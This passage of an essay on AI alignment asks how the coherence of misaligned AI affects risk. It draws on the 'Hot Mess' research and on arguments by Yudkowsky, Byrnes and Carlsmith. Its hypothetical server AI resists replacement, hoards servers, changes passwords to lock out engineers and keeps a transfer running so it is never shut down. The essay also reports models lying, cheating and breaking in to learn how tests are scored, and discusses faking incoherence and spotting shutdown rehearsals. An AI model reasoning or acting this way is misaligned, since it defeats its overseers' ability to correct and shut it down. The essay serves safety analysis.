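The main experiments took place in the summer of 2025. AI systems can now finish much longer tasks, so a task that was long for Sonnet 4 may be short for a current model. Repeating the experiments on this year's models would show whether the pattern depends on a task's length or on how close the task is to the limit of a model's abilities. No such repeat seems to be well known, but several other studies are relevant.

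*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded less often as tasks became longer. On embodied tasks, in which the model acts through a body, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7%. Its results varied most at the two middle lengths, where the standard deviation over three runs was 17 and 23 percentage points, compared with 6 at both the shortest and longest lengths. Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 96% to 4%.

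If a whole task counts only as a pass or a failure, error-incoherence can't be higher than the average success rate. On the longest tasks, GPT-5-mini's would be at most about 0.07, so nearly all its error would be bias. That looks like the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found, but the model might fail in a different way each time, which a pass-or-fail record would hide. The trend towards inconsistent errors can therefore depend on how finely researchers record what went wrong.

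*Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes dividing the variance in success on long tasks by the variance on short ones, and predicts that this ratio will be much greater than 1 for all models. If every step had the same independent chance of failing, the variance would rise with task length, peak and then fall. The paper predicts that real agents will vary more than this because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

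*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The models were therefore inconsistent from run to run, although an agent that became confused usually stayed confused for the rest of that run.

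*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests a way to find the cause of such failures. An agent may lose sight of an instruction it read long ago, it may never look for information that would have warned it, or it may understand the situation and still choose badly. Researchers could repeat the instruction just before the decision, then give the agent a way to ask for more information. If the agent still failed after both changes, that would suggest the problem lies in its values. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency on long tasks, but reports no results. Vending-Bench gives some reason to doubt this prediction, since the meltdowns showed no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

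### When the timetable is wrong

Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias. A model may depart consistently from the objective its developers trained it on, or that objective may differ from what the developers wanted. More capable models should depart less from the training objective, whether consistently or inconsistently, but they will also follow a badly chosen objective more reliably. The researchers therefore worry that flaws in the objective could cause most of the errors in very capable systems.

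They didn't think their tasks had meaningful flaws of this kind, so the experiment couldn't show how common such errors will be. The break-in at Hugging Face may be an example, since the agents seemed to break in mainly to understand how a test was scored. Adding tasks with flawed scoring to the experiment would show whether more capable models exploit the same flaw more consistently.

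## How dangerous is a system that pursues goals without much coherence?

If an AI system has the wrong goal, the harm it does depends partly on how coherently it pursues that goal. A laser-like system would resist correction and gather resources whenever doing so helped it achieve the goal. A less coherent system might do these things only some of the time, which might make it easier to correct, or just harder to predict.

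Suppose a mail-order company puts an AI in charge of the servers that run its website and store its orders. The company wants its customers to be able to shop safely. But training rewarded the AI according to a monitor, a program that checks whether the website responds, and the AI now wants the monitor to record as many hours of "website up" as possible. These goals usually call for the same actions, but they conflict when the engineers want to take the site down to fix a security hole, or to replace the AI.

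This AI could come in three versions. In the coherent version, every part of the AI pursues its hours every day. The erratic version usually pursues them too, but it abandons jobs halfway and undoes its earlier work. The rich version is just as erratic, but it controls a hundred thousand servers and the company's bank account.

### Why would it mind being switched off?

The coherent version can lack corrigibility, the readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose it expects the website to be up for 8,750 of next year's 8,760 hours if it stays in charge, and for 8,700 if the engineers replace it. Replacement would then mean 50 fewer hours of uptime. If it has a 10% chance of preventing the replacement, and a failed attempt wouldn't reduce uptime, trying adds five hours on average.

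Resource-seeking means acquiring money, computers or influence because they help with almost any goal. Suppose each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the website works as long as one server does. The site is then down for about 88 hours a year with one server, 53 minutes with two, and half a minute with three. A fourth would remove most of that half-minute. Server costs don't count in the AI's goal, so the coherent version always has a reason to buy another.

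Coherence alone doesn't lead an AI to avoid shutdown or gather resources. An AI that wanted above all to obey its engineers could be perfectly coherent and switch itself off when they asked. But if a system already has reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources, coherence makes it act on them every time.

Yudkowsky thought the conflict ran deeper. In his dialogue with Ngo, he called corrigibility "anticoherent", meaning that it goes against the ability to make powerful plans rather than just being separate from it. He gave an example of a supposed solution that wouldn't scale, a system that learns only from situations it has been in and can't imagine new ones. If its training leaves out shutdowns, it never learns to avoid them.

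A server AI that ran entirely on habit might be safe in this way, but it couldn't repair a fault nobody had seen before. To be very useful, it would have to imagine new faults without also planning how to avoid being replaced.

### Fourteen minutes a day

As Soares paraphrased him, Ngo hoped that people could get valuable work from systems that aren't laser-like while learning to align them. Ngo suggested that such systems could make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor choice of task because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered even more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

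Ngo's hope looks reasonable for the erratic server AI, which does a lot of useful work. When it causes damage, the engineers can read the logs, restore the data and try a different kind of training. They may learn things about the AI that they couldn't have learned from a weaker one.

Yudkowsky said that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share has to be small enough that the system never finishes the thought that some action would kill them. He expected the first usable alignment method, if there ever is one, to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it doesn't need.

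Fourteen minutes might be enough for the coherent version, since it could plan how to lock the engineers out and spend the rest of the day carrying it out. The erratic version might not follow through. If the plan has 20 steps and the AI has an even chance of taking each one, it completes the plan about once in a million attempts. But if the plan has only one step, such as changing the passwords, it succeeds half the time. Incoherence therefore protects people from long plans much better than from short ones. It also protects them less if the AI writes its plan in its notes and later works through it like any other list of jobs.

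The 1% argument is more persuasive for nanomachines than for servers. One hidden flaw might be enough to make a nanomachine design lethal, and the operators would build the nanomachine themselves. The rich server AI is also worrying because it can make many attempts. If each of its hundred thousand servers runs a separate copy that tries the 20-step plan once a day, one copy will succeed about every ten days.

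### French poetry at the power station

Sohl-Dickstein thought that AI systems that don't pursue a consistent goal pose risks more like industrial accidents or misinformation than a takeover. *The Hot Mess of AI* makes a similar prediction based on its experiments. The accompanying blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Our erratic AI might delete the old backup of the company's orders, start making a new one, and switch to tidying the log files before finishing it.

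Sohl-Dickstein saw one advantage in incoherence. A very coherent AI with a subtly wrong goal may seem cooperative until it turns on people, but he expected an incoherent one to be obviously incoherent at every stage of development. Jakub doubted this, partly because a clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is.

Even engineers who know that an AI is erratic may not be able to predict what it will do next. Suppose it has a one in 10,000 chance each day of deleting a company's orders. A hundred-day trial has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If 5,000 companies install the same AI, one of them will lose its orders every two days on average.

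Engineers already have good ways to prevent accidents like this. The company could keep a backup that the AI can't reach, or require three copies of the AI to approve every deletion. If each copy wrongly approves 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will do so one time in a million. Copies of one model will share some mistakes, so the real rate would be higher. And the check wouldn't stop the coherent version if all three copies pursued the same wrong goal.

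An "industrial accident" can be catastrophic. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal killed thousands of people, though nobody at the factory was pursuing a wrong goal. Unlike a factory, an AI that seeks resources even occasionally might make its own accidents bigger, so the comparison to industrial accidents fits the erratic version better than the rich one.

The server AI also has a separate problem, which *The Hot Mess of AI* warns about: its goal was badly chosen. Its training rewarded the monitor's record rather than what the customers needed.

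### Helicopters, roads and Congress

In a reply to Sohl-Dickstein that Jakub quotes, Lauro Langosco thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment than how coherent it is. He argued that too much influence will kill people if it is directed at an outcome they can't choose. Humans may be incoherent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly appear by accident.

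Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this. He suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it uses coherently. If total capability grows faster than the fraction shrinks, a system can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. With some invented numbers, the three versions of the server AI might look like this:

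| Version | Total capability | Fraction used coherently | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Erratic | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Rich | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 |

The rich version wastes 95% of its capability and still gets more than five times as much done as the coherent one. The formula also doesn't account for what the other 9,500 units are doing, and they may be idle or deleting other people's files.

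Jakub used the United States Congress, which Sohl-Dickstein's survey had ranked among the least coherent organisations, to make the same point. He thought that if Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still seek resources effectively. An agent only has to be somewhat coherent, not supercoherent, to do that.

These examples assume the system already has power. Gaining power usually takes a long series of actions that fit together, which an erratic system is bad at. But people can also give a system power. The rich couple who kept reversing each other's orders needn't have earned their money, and a company that is pleased with its server AI may give it control of the bank account to save time. So coherence matters more to whether an AI can seize influence than to what it can do with influence it already has.

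Several erratic systems may also together do things that none could do alone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from perfectly coordinated. According to Jakub, Sohl-Dickstein himself found it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes.

Langosco also expected sufficiently capable systems to stop making mistakes that humans can exploit, such as not noticing that a programmer could shut them down. Such systems may well notice the threat, but they could still do nothing about it, just as many people know they ought to make a will and die without one.

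### Wanting things along the way

A system might also be coherent and safe if it has the right kind of preferences. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, considers this in *Foom & Doom 2*. He uses "consequentialist preferences" to mean preferences about the state of the world after a course of action, especially long after. An agent may also have preferences about what happens along the way.

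An AI that manages a server might have mixed preferences: it wants to keep the website up and to do what the engineers ask while it works. It could pursue both preferences with laser-like coherence and still switch off when asked. Coherence would make it safer, since an erratic AI with the same preferences might only sometimes do what the engineers ask.

Byrnes strongly expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because wanting results is the best way to accomplish ambitious things. He thinks it could have other preferences as well, and responds to three arguments that it couldn't.

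One argument is that AIs which care only about results will outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that he mainly expects a single AI to become dominant, which would only need to care about results enough to stop rivals from appearing. His reply doesn't help much if there are many AIs. A company whose AI never takes its site down for security updates might attract customers from one whose AI does so when its engineers ask, at least until someone hacks the first company's site.

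Another argument is that when an AI reflects on its preferences, its preferences about results will override the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, may use all her intelligence to be one. He says some people instead picture the other preferences as rules that the AI grudgingly follows while it searches for loopholes.

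Byrnes takes the argument from training more seriously. If a reward depends only on the behaviour that trainers can see, it may teach an AI to hide misbehaviour rather than avoid it. He believes the human brain produces kindness with a different sort of reward, but nobody yet knows how to write one for an AI.

A commenter raised the further problem that an AI that objects to committing murder won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection. Our server AI might always obey the engineers, yet write a program that restarts the website whenever it goes down, even if the engineers took it down themselves.

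Byrnes answered that an AI could want the world to have some property continuously. An AI that only wants you to end up with power might lock you up, take all the power for itself and hand it to you later, but it can't do that if it wants you to have power the whole time. Likewise, a server AI that wants the engineers to be able to stop the website at any moment has a reason to give them that ability in every program it writes.

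Byrnes presented his view as a disagreement with Yudkowsky, who he thought expected nearly pure consequentialism by default. The same commenter thought Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, and Byrnes added a note to the essay saying that he might have. His distinction is useful either way, because it separates how well a system pursues its preferences from what those preferences are about.

### An AI that turns down power

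The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar hope in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with alien drives, and that such AIs will be catastrophic once they are powerful enough.

Carlsmith grants that if an AI has long-term goals and pursues them extremely hard, the future will be roughly worthless to humans unless the goals are exactly right. But he thinks people don't need to build an AI like that. Even one with perfect long-term goals would have reasons to take over the world. He would rather have an AI that follows instructions and rejects any opportunity to "go rogue", such as by resisting shutdown. Its motives could be quite strange as long as it behaved this way in every situation it actually faced.

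For Carlsmith, whether an AI goes rogue depends on several things besides its ambition, which is how much it wants the power. It may be satisfied with what it can get by behaving well, object to the means, or want to avoid the results of failing. The server AI's numbers show how these can outweigh a wrong goal. It stands to gain 50 hours by preventing its replacement. Suppose that if it tries and fails, the engineers will install a cruder system that keeps the site up for only 8,600 hours, 100 fewer than the replacement they had planned. If p is the chance of success, the expected gain in hours is

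50p − 100(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. Now suppose the AI also dislikes defying the engineers as much as it dislikes losing 60 hours. It won't try even if it is certain to succeed, because 50 − 60 is negative. The engineers can then replace its goal, which is still as wrong as before.

The erratic version is less dependable. If its dislike of defiance averages 60 hours but sometimes drops to 40, a sure success is worth a net 10 hours to it on those days. The rich version has the same drops, and it has far more ways to make success nearly certain.

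An AI may also find a way of keeping its power that its objections don't cover. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour". The server AI dislikes defying the engineers, but it may not mind arranging things so that they never give the order. For example, it could keep a delicate transfer of customer data running day and night, so that nobody dares to switch it off.

Carlsmith considers this worry most serious when an AI has very many routes to power. Suppose the AI has an independent 95% chance of refusing each route. The chance that it would refuse all of them is 36% if there are 20 routes, and about 1 in 28,000 if there are 200. This is why he wants people to restrict an AI's options as well as shape its motives. The calculation is too pessimistic if a single motive would make the AI refuse many routes, so the refusals aren't independent. An AI that checked whether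 every action followed the letter and spirit of the engineers' instructions might refuse the endless data transfer too.

Carlsmith has in mind a motive that concerns the AI's immediate action rather than a target to maximise over time. Someone who won't lie may refuse to tell a lie today even if she knows that her honesty will lead her to tell five lies next week. A fixed wish to minimise lies wouldn't explain her refusal, but her choices at any one moment can still be consistent. Carlsmith thinks an AI could follow instructions in the same way, even an instruction to shut down, which would stop it from following any more.

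He is hopeful mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he wants to use for safety research. He still thinks that if AIs are smarter than humans and have alien drives, relying on them to turn down power would be extremely dangerous, and he wants people to move on from that situation quickly.

### Which version has the company got?

These positions lead to different priorities. People who fear a laser-like planner will want to detect hidden goals before the system acts on them. Anyone who expects accidents has more reason to work on reliability. Langosco's reply suggests limiting influence, and Byrnes and Carlsmith put more weight on shaping motives. How much each kind of work helps depends on the AI:

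| Kind of work | Coherent version | Erratic version | Rich version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden goals | Urgent, since the AI may behave well until it can win | Less urgent, since the AI often gives itself away | Useful, but much of the danger comes from lapses |
| Improving reliability | May help the AI pursue the wrong goal | Prevents many accidents | Prevents accidents but makes the AI more effective |
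| Limiting influence | Works until the AI finds a way round the limits | Keeps accidents small | Urgent, since one lapse can do great harm |
| Shaping motives | Removes the reason to resist | Helps on the days when the motives hold | Helps, but rare lapses still cost a lot |

*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that if capable AI is more likely to be erratic than to pursue a goal nobody trained it for, research on flawed training goals becomes relatively more important. In our case, the engineers should start by replacing the monitor with a better measure of whether customers can shop safely.

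Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper largely rules out deceptive scheming by assumption, as RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A company therefore can't use the paper's results to conclude that its own AI isn't scheming.

If the company doesn't know which version it has, limiting the AI's influence is the safest first step, since it helps somewhat in all three cases. However, an AI that can't change anything on the servers can't repair them.

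### An AI that restarts whatever stops

Companies will want to fix an erratic AI's faults, but doing so could make a wrong goal more dangerous. Suppose engineers train their AI to keep track of long jobs and recover from interruptions, and its chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 99%. Its chance of completing a 20-step plan then rises from 12% to 82%, whether the plan is to move the database or to keep the engineers out. Because shutdown is also an interruption, the AI may also learn to restart itself after being shut down.

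Byrnes compares this trade-off to an exchange rate. In his simplified picture, a language model trained on human text behaves decently much of the time. Some of its other behaviour only looks decent and would turn bad given the opportunity, and some is incoherent or grumpy. Training on human approval removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour, but doesn't distinguish real decency from the imitation. Training on success at tasks then favours whatever works, including deception. The resulting model is more competent, but has a higher ratio of scheming to decent behaviour.

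Byrnes's argument is a sketch and isn't based on measurements. As partial support, he cites heavy users who reported that newer reasoning models lied and cheated much more than earlier ones. Some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. He expects developers to fix those bugs, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the lying and cheating entirely.

Some ways of improving reliability should add less danger than others. A separate program that blocks the deletion of an old backup until it has read the new one prevents the accident without teaching the AI anything. Training the AI to overcome every obstacle by itself, by contrast, gives it a skill that it can use for any goal.

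Sohl-Dickstein suggested watching whether AI systems start to become more coherent as they become more intelligent, which he would take as a warning of the more frightening kind of misalignment. The company could look for a narrower sign by rehearsing a shutdown after each round of training. If the AI abandons fewer jobs but also restarts itself more often, the engineers are making it less corrigible as they make it more reliable. They should also make some rehearsals indistinguishable from real shutdowns, because a coherent AI that recognised a rehearsal could let them switch it off and wait to resist a real one.
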